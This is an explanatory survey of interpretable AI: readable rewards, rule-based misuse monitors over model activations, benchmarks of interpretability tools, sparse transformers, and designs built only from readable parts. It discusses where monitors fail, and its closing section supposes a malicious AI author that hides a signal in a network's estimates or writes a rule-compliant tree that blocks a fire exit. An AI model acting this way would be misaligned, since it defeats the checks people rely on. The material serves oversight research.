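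A readable reward makes a judge's errors easier to locate. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an answer either meets each criterion or doesn't, and the reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. Suppose there are ten equally weighted criteria. The judge used in training marks nine as met, for a reward of 0.9, but a stronger judge marks only six of those nine as met. The difference of 0.3 comes from three specific criteria, which developers can then rewrite or drop. With a single overall score, they would know only that the judges disagreed. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and neither judge checks for anything outside the listed criteria.

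So the evidence that interpretable rewards make faults easier to diagnose is stronger than the evidence that they are harder to hack. Gaebler and colleagues made two faults less likely, one by changing a bad weight and the other by leaving out a feature that would have let the reward learn a bias. But they selected from a fixed set of answers, which gave the model little opportunity to search for ways to raise its score. Their results don't show what would happen if the model kept generating new answers and learning from the rewards those answers received.

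### Rules over a model's internal activity

A monitor checks a model while people use it. Many monitors read only the text, but some use the model's internal activity. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) combines the second approach with written rules. Its monitor checks the internal activity for 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing payment tools.

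To create training examples, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write a few hundred short texts for each element. They asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its internal activity. They then trained a small neural network to recognise the elements from this activity. The network checks the text as the model generates it, adds less than 1% to the running time, and can detect several elements at once.

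The rules combine these elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away information or opening harmful links, is:

```
create content
AND (tell someone to click
     OR tell someone to provide something
     OR personal information)
```

An element counts as present if the detector finds it anywhere in the conversation. The table applies the rule to three invented conversations, assuming that every detector is correct.

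| Conversation | Create content | Click | Provide | Personal information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email tells customers to enter their password through a link | yes | yes | yes | yes | alarm |
| The model explains why people shouldn't share passwords | no | no | no | yes | no alarm |
| A museum newsletter ends with "click here for opening times" | yes | yes | no | no | alarm |

The newsletter is harmless, so the rule is too broad, and anyone who reads the rule can see why. A company that sends newsletters could rewrite the rule without retraining the detector, as long as the new version used only existing elements. Reading a rule can also reveal mistakes in it. In *GAVEL*, the plain-language version of this rule lists "grant" where the formula has "provide", although these are separate elements.

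Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including scams, racist content and attacks on databases. For each kind, GPT-4.1 generated 500 harmless conversations on similar subjects and 150 harmful ones, 50 of which the researchers set aside to adjust the detector. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations that cause no alarm. The detection rates below are calculated from those figures.

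| Monitor | Detection, average | False alarms, average | Detection, phishing | False alarms, phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 92% | under 1% | 94% | 0% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity for each kind of misuse | 91% | 7% | 99% | 35% |
| Llama Guard 4, which reads the text | 89% | 3% | 98% | 0% |

GAVEL and the classifier detected about the same share of misuse, so the rules' main advantage was fewer false alarms. The phishing classifier probably learned to recognise the general subject, while GAVEL's rule required a particular combination.

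A language model that reads the conversation can also do well. GPT-4 matched GAVEL on plain violations when the researchers told it what to look for. But it detected only 24% of cases in which a model worked self-promotion into medical advice, compared with GAVEL's 73%.

The false-alarm rate was higher on some ordinary conversations. GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of those in one public collection and 0.8% in another. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations are misuse and GAVEL detects 92 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 8.8%, it would also flag about 8,800 harmless conversations, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. At 0.8%, about 10% would be correct. Blocking users automatically would be risky at either rate, though people could review the alarms.

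### An OR of ANDs

Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, describe a similar monitor, also known as ConceptGuard, which doesn't start with a list of named elements. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent another network's activity with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The general form of its rule is an OR of ANDs:

block if (f₁ > t₁ AND f₂ > t₂) OR (f₃ > t₃ AND f₄ > t₄) OR …

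Each f is the strength of a feature and each t is its threshold. This is a rule set in which every rule has the outcome "block". Suppose f₁ responds to weapons, f₂ to instructions, and both thresholds are 0.5. A prompt with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 satisfies the first pair, so the monitor blocks it. A prompt with strengths of 0.8 and 0.1 doesn't, though another pair might still block it.

The autoencoder had 8,192 features, and the researchers kept 134 that were active often enough and seemed to respond to meaningful content. Most of their rules only counted how many features were above their thresholds. They didn't test rules that combined particular features, like the one in the example. The table gives the results for 250 harmful and 250 safe prompts, using the best settings they found for each rule.

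| Method | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Block if all 134 features are active | 0% | 0% |
| Block if any feature is active | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Block if at least eight are active on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, a learned classifier | 39.2% | 0% |
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |

The best counting rule detected twice as many harmful prompts as the classifier, but it also blocked more than a fifth of the safe ones, which would be unacceptable in most products.

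False alarms build up quickly when a rule joins its conditions with OR, as the rule that blocks on any feature does. If each feature were wrongly active in only 2% of safe prompts, independently of the others, at least one would be active in 93% of safe prompts. Adding conditions with AND reduces false alarms but gives the monitor more ways to miss real misuse.

The counting rules are easy to follow but explain little. All 134 features responded strongly to several themes, and 131 responded to the broad category "illegal and dangerous activities", so a reader can't learn what was wrong with a prompt from the fact that eight were active. GAVEL's named elements are more informative, if the names are accurate.

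Both monitors apply a readable rule to the outputs of learned detectors, which can be wrong. If a detector mistakes a firm reminder about a tax bill for a threat, GAVEL's rule for tax scams will raise an alarm, and the record will list "threat" as a reason. The alarm is false even though the rule was applied correctly. Concept leakage can cause the same problem in image models, where a score may depend on more than its name suggests. Reading the rule therefore can't replace testing each detector on conversations where people have checked which elements are present.

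### Trees as known answers

Researchers have many tools for studying what a network has learned, but they rarely know the correct answer, so they can't easily tell whether a tool works. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) solve this by choosing decision trees and training language models to follow them.

Each model receives ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and answers yes or no. The correct answer comes from a random tree that uses one to four of the fields. The researchers trained 720 such models, starting from Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, and kept only those that answered correctly more than 95% of the time. The trees covered three subjects: buying a car, choosing a film, and violating a safety policy under different levels of oversight.

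A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each answer, another third learned to give a false reason based on unrelated fields, and the rest had no training in explanation.

For each model, an AI agent saw ten inputs with the model's answers. In most conditions, it also saw the output of one tool for the same inputs. The agent wrote down a rule, and another language model used that rule to predict the answers to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often the predictions were right. Guessing would be right about half the time.

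| Information available | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
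| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for explanations worked best when they were true, but made predictions slightly worse when they were false. Someone auditing a real model may not know whether its explanations are true.

Of the tools that look inside the network, only gradients and relevance patching consistently improved predictions. Gradients measure how much the answer would change if the network's representation of a field changed slightly, and relevance patching is a related method. The other tools in the table, including sparse autoencoders, which Aswal and Hudelot's monitor relies on, helped little or not at all.

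Zhong and colleagues examined why. Whether a field belonged to the hidden tree explained 56% of the variation in the field's score under relevance patching, but at most 2% under the tools that didn't help. Several of those tools mainly reflected which field the model was reading, whether or not that field affected the answer.

A method with no access to the network's internals did nearly as well as gradients. It generated many trees that fitted the ten examples and combined their predictions by vote, and it was right 77.1% of the time for models with no explanation training. But it relied on the fact that the hidden rule was a tree, and nobody has that information about an ordinary language model.

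Accuracy fell quickly as the trees became deeper. The table covers models without explanation training.

| Depth of tree | Ten examples only | Examples and relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% |

A tree of depth four has 16 leaves, so ten examples leave at least six unseen. Relevance patching helped more with finding which fields mattered than with finding the thresholds and how the splits fitted together. At depth four, it raised the F1 score for identifying the right fields from 34 to 57, where a perfect list scores 100.

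The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. It tested 78 versions, and the best was only one or two percentage points more accurate than relevance patching.

Better results are possible under other conditions. Boix-Adserà recovered trees of depth five almost exactly, but his algorithm was designed to find trees, and his networks were trained only on trees. The agents in *Pando* might also do better if they could choose which inputs to test. But its models were small, and their inputs came as ten labelled fields. An auditor of a real language model would have no such list, and no hidden tree to check the answer against.

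## Could a highly capable AI be built only from interpretable models?

An auditor of a language model has to work out what the model learned in training. Some researchers would avoid that problem by building the whole AI system from parts that people can read. Most of the designs discussed so far still include a neural network, and proofs about a decision tree in the same system don't cover what the network does. If every part were readable, engineers could check them all for faults before switching the system on, and replace a faulty part without retraining the rest.

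Another argument for restricting how developers build an AI comes from computer security. Programmers can often prove that software is safe if it was written with a proof in mind, but proving even simple things about an arbitrary program from the internet is far harder. Similarly, developers may never manage to secure an AI that they built by whatever method worked.

### A network built as a tree

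*Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, an essay by the machine-learning engineer Nathan Helm-Burger, sets out one such plan. He likes neural-backed trees, but points out that they break up only a network's last layer and leave the rest as a large black box. He would turn the whole network into a tree of small networks, in which each split sends an input to the branch that handles inputs of that kind. Branches could rejoin where a strict tree was too limiting.

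Helm-Burger starts from a hypothetical future model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights). When he wrote, researchers had understood one part of an image network, with about 50,000 parameters, well enough to rebuild it by hand. He assumed that a couple of years of progress would raise this limit to 500,000. Modules of that size would divide the model into 600 million pieces, far too many to inspect. He would accept about 500,000 modules, or 2.5 × 10¹¹ parameters in total, so the designers would have to make the model about a thousand times smaller without losing much of its ability.

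Helm-Burger finds this plausible because he expects the natural abstraction hypothesis to be roughly true. According to this hypothesis, fairly simple concepts are enough to describe the world well, and capable minds of different kinds tend to arrive at similar ones. Modules that could exchange only such concepts might be smaller and easier to interpret. If the hypothesis is wrong, this restriction would make the system perform worse.

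Even after a thousandfold reduction, a person inspecting one module every working day would need about 2,000 years. The modules also form about 125 billion pairs, so the designers would have to limit both the size of the modules and which ones exchange information. A critic of a similar plan argued that people's reading time already made up more than 99% of the cost of understanding an image network, and this share would not fall as networks grew.

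The tree would at least make repairs easier. Developers could cut off a branch that had specialised in abusive comments, or retrain a faulty branch on the data that reached it. They could also test whether they understood a module by writing a replacement by hand, swapping it in, and checking whether the system did almost as well after some further training. Helm-Burger planned to try the design on GPT-2, but so far he had only adapted an existing program for tree-shaped networks and run it on simple tabular data.

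### Scaling up only while predictions hold

Other researchers would start with an architecture small enough that they definitely understand it. Before enlarging it, they would predict what the new version will learn from a given set of data and how quickly, then train it and compare. If a prediction failed, they would return to the theory. They would enlarge the system in smaller steps as it approached human abilities.

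Each module would have its own function, and the system would reason in a form that people can inspect directly, such as a graph of linked concepts. An attempt to deceive its operators would then have to appear in the graph. The researchers accept that they may not fully achieve this. The underlying mathematics may need some translation before people can read it, and reasoning in ordinary language might be too imprecise.

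This plan gives developers a clear signal to stop, but following it could put them at a disadvantage. Training a whole system together is powerful partly because nobody has to decide in advance what each part should do, and developers who build one module at a time give up much of that benefit. Those who stop whenever a prediction fails may also fall behind competitors who don't.

### The label argument

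Both plans assume that a model made of meaningful parts is easier to understand than an ordinary neural network. John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) challenges a common version of this assumption. His example is a causal diagram of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The argument has four steps:

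1. The mathematics doesn't use the labels. The same equations could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, and how these affect someone's sleep.
2. Replacing "sprinkler" with a random string therefore changes nothing in the model, although the diagram now looks much harder to interpret.
3. Interpreting a neural network means linking its internal parts to things in the world, for example by finding a unit that reliably responds to trees.
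4. The equivalent task for the causal model is to ignore the labels and work out what each variable corresponds to, which is just as hard.

Wentworth adds that labels can make people think they understand a variable when they don't. A neural network's units have no labels, which at least accurately reflects how little people understand them.

The argument applies directly to a tree that tests learned quantities. Here is a small tree for the warehouse robot, with its label and without:

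```
person_ahead > 0.9?          q7 > 0.9?
├─ yes: stop                 ├─ yes: stop
└─ no:  proceed              └─ no:  proceed
```

Both versions make the robot do the same thing. The words "person ahead" are no evidence that the network's score rises when a person is there and stays low otherwise. Someone has to test that on images, as they would for a unit deep inside a network. Careful wording doesn't remove the need for testing. Mesabah and colleagues' trees used plain-language questions about digits, and GPT-4o often answered them incorrectly.

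The argument is much weaker for the robot's speed, v. Engineers built the speed sensor and can calibrate it, so they have good reason to trust the label on v. One commenter argues more generally that hand-built models are interpretable because people chose what each part would mean, and that people could do the same for a small neural network. On this view, deep learning is hard to interpret because the meanings are set during training rather than by people, and a symbolic model that learned its own variables would have the same problem.

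Part of the disagreement is over what "interpretable" means. In *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*, Khripin imagines a handwritten program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. He calls it interpretable because anyone can see in advance that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth calls it uninterpretable because anyone who takes its output to mean "tree" will be wrong. A decision tree's structure gives people the understanding Khripin wants. To get the understanding Wentworth wants when the inputs are learned, people have to test separately whether those inputs mean what they seem to mean.

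*A new approach to interpretability round trip neural network* (2026) offers a newer answer to Wentworth. It discusses Sutra, a system that compiles symbolic code into a neural network. The post argues that people can check whether the code and the network behave identically without relying on the variables' names. If the check succeeds, reading the code is as good as reading the network. But the check can't establish that a variable called "person" responds to people, so Wentworth's main point stands.

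### Does structure help anyway?

Several of Wentworth's readers replied that structure is useful even if nobody can trust the labels. One compared neural networks with Bayes nets, which link variables by probabilities, as in the sprinkler diagram. An AI based on a Bayes net calculates its answers by a known procedure, while a neural network can learn almost any procedure, so the Bayes net has fewer places where a dangerous computation could go unnoticed. If researchers found that a neural network was internally running inference on a large Bayes net, they would consider it a major advance, and anyone who uses a Bayes net directly already has that knowledge. Another participant partly agreed but pointed out that a Bayes net without its inference procedure is a circuit, much like a neural network.

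The reply is stronger for a single decision tree, which can only compare numbers and follow branches, and has no memory in which to keep a plan. But a tree that can read its own earlier outputs, like the trees that Gan and colleagues studied, does have such a memory. A system of trees that could plan well could therefore also hold plans that its developers hadn't noticed.

Another reply is that a symbolic model may need far fewer parts to do the same job. One commenter imagines a task that takes 5 unlabelled parameters in a symbolic model and 5,000 in a neural network. The symbolic model is easier to understand. With a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, the ratio is the same, but nobody can understand either model. The commenter suggests that Wentworth should have claimed only that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too.

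Large readable models exist, as xuan points out in *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan (which calculates how light forms an image) and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. No single person may understand all of Unity, but people designed it and can work out what any part does. Wentworth replies to such examples that variables in ordinary software also drift from what their names suggest, which causes many bugs. Programmers find and fix most of these bugs, so his point seems to show that reading software is hard but still works.

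Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, agreed with xuan that readable models can be useful, but he thinks any model simple enough to read is too simple for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Such a system would need to know that tyres are usually black, that some people consider it bad taste to wear white after Labor Day, and which inequality to try on a certain kind of mathematical problem. He fears that a model containing all such knowledge might be a billion times more complicated than existing symbolic models of handwriting, and no longer readable.

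Byrnes (2025) develops this into a dilemma in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*. If people write every fact into the source code, the code becomes too long to follow, because even "tyres are black" needs exceptions for other colours and for mud. If the system learns the facts instead, its learning algorithm may be short and clear, as GPT-3's was, but that doesn't make what it learned readable. This matches Barnett's distinction between knowing a training procedure and knowing its result.

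Commenters on that essay suggested that a learning algorithm could store each concept in a standard format, so that a person could look up any one of a billion concepts and see how the system uses it. Another suggestion was to leave the system's model of the world opaque and require only its goals to be readable. But a readable goal such as "never injure a person" still depends on the opaque part to recognise people and injuries, so the label argument applies here too.

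*Research Agenda*, a plan for building readable models of the world, cites the human mind as proof that such models are possible, since people can pick out and reason with their own concepts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can't explain in detail how they recognise a cat, and a person's access to their own concepts doesn't let anyone else read them. A critic of the plan guessed, with great uncertainty, that a readable model of the world from a tenth-generation GPT would be about as useful as an ordinary sixth-generation GPT.

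Helm-Burger also doubts that labels and symbolic form would be enough. In his reply to Khripin, he imagines that someone could turn a neural network into a neatly labelled Bayes net with a billion nodes. He would find it somewhat easier to interpret than the original network, but would not trust it with decisions about humanity's fate. If making such use safe took 1,000 units of progress, he guesses that the conversion would provide between one and five.

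### What readable training costs

Even if a readable system is possible, it may cost too much to train. One commenter in an online discussion of training networks to be interpretable estimated that useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. A network is sparse if most of its weights are zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. If the estimate is right, a sparse equivalent of a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

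OpenAI has trained small language models in this way on Python code (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each, removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

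One of these circuits, with nine connections, determines whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects the opening mark, another identifies its type, and a later part of the model copies that type to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model output the wrong closing bracket. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, so studying a sparse model can reveal weaknesses in others.

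Gao and colleagues call their models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Part of the inefficiency probably arises because training still calculates an update for every weight, including the 999 in 1,000 that it then resets to zero. The researchers also struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They needed about a day of work to interpret each of three circuits chosen because they looked simple, whereas each of Helm-Burger's modules could have 500,000 parameters. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of what the sparse models compute remain uninterpreted.

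A researcher who had worked on sparse training called the commenter's range of 100 to 1,000 quite pessimistic, because the team had focused on making the method work at all. The researcher doubted that sparse training would ever be as efficient as ordinary training, but thought the gap could shrink a lot.

The trade-off between capability and interpretability isn't fixed, however. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and easier to interpret. A readable model far behind the best could also be useful for research. The researcher who defended the method equated a hundredfold disadvantage with about one generation of GPT, and argued that people would learn a great deal about how such models work from a fully readable GPT-3. That is a good reason to build one, but it wouldn't persuade a company to sell a readable model instead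 of a better opaque one.

### Explaining a network after training

The alternative is to train an ordinary network and explain it afterwards, which doesn't reduce its ability. OpenAI is exploring this too, because ordinary networks take less compute to run. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activity at each layer. Training rewards the sparse model when passing part of the ordinary model's calculation through it barely changes the output. The results are preliminary. Even if the method works on large models, the sparse model will be a post-hoc explanation, and may differ from the ordinary network in the rare cases that matter most.

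Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents a method for extracting readable programs from some small trained transformers. The programs are in RASP, a programming language. Software could already convert RASP programs into transformers, but nobody could do the reverse. The extracted programs work for inputs of any length and don't depend on a particular wording of the prompt. But these transformers had learned simple algorithms, so the result doesn't show that a model that can write essays contains a program short enough to read.

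In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish research that aims to understand a network completely from research that uses partial understanding for specific safety tasks. They are unsure whether current methods can catch the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and they warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. Zhong and colleagues' experiments support that warning, since several popular tools gave little or no help in finding a hidden tree with at most four levels.

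Neither sparse training nor explaining a network after training has produced a highly capable model that people fully understand. Explaining a network afterwards is still more practical for a company that already has a capable one, because even a partial explanation may reveal a fault, and the company doesn't have to train a weaker model to get it.

### An opaque author of readable programs

Helm-Burger's essay also describes a compromise in which a powerful opaque AI writes programs but never acts in the world. People could edit each program, and would use it only once they fully understood it. Yakushev and colleagues' language-model agent already works like this on a small scale, since its finished trees make predictions without it.

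The main advantage is that people don't have to trust the model's author. If an opaque AI proposes a new tree for the warehouse robot, a program can check every leaf and prove that the tree always outputs "stop" when d is at most 2. The proof holds even if the AI was careless or malicious.

The form of the program matters as much as its length. For example, a few lines of code can start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat, but for decades nobody could prove whether this always reaches 1. A decision tree can't contain a puzzle like this, because it has no loops. For more general code, Helm-Burger would have people use only programs they can validate. They would have to give up some useful programs, including safe ones that nobody could prove safe.

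People would still have to trust that their list of requirements was complete. If nobody thought to require that robots keep the fire exit clear, the AI could write a tree that satisfies every stated rule but parks idle robots in front of the exit between two and three in the morning. A split on the time of day would look strange to any reader of a tree with five leaves, but people might miss it in a tree with 10,000. Because many trees usually fit a task about equally well, a malicious author would have plenty to choose from, and a careless one could easily include something like the asthma rule by accident.

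They would also have to trust the program's inputs, which no proof about the tree covers. The danger is greater if the same AI trained the network that estimates distances, because the AI could hide a signal in the estimates and write a tree that responds to it. Each part might look harmless when people examined it alone.

The checking software has to be correct as well, and the AI must be able to affect the world only through programs that people have approved. If those programs became too long for people to read, another AI could read and describe them, but people would then be trusting its description. Managers might also be tempted to approve a program that performed well in tests before anyone fully understood it.

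This arrangement suits jobs that a small program can do, such as controlling a simple robot or deciding which payments need a second signature. It is much less useful for holding a conversation or working on an unfamiliar scientific problem, because nobody knows of a small, readable program that does these things well. For now, the opaque model has to do that work itself.
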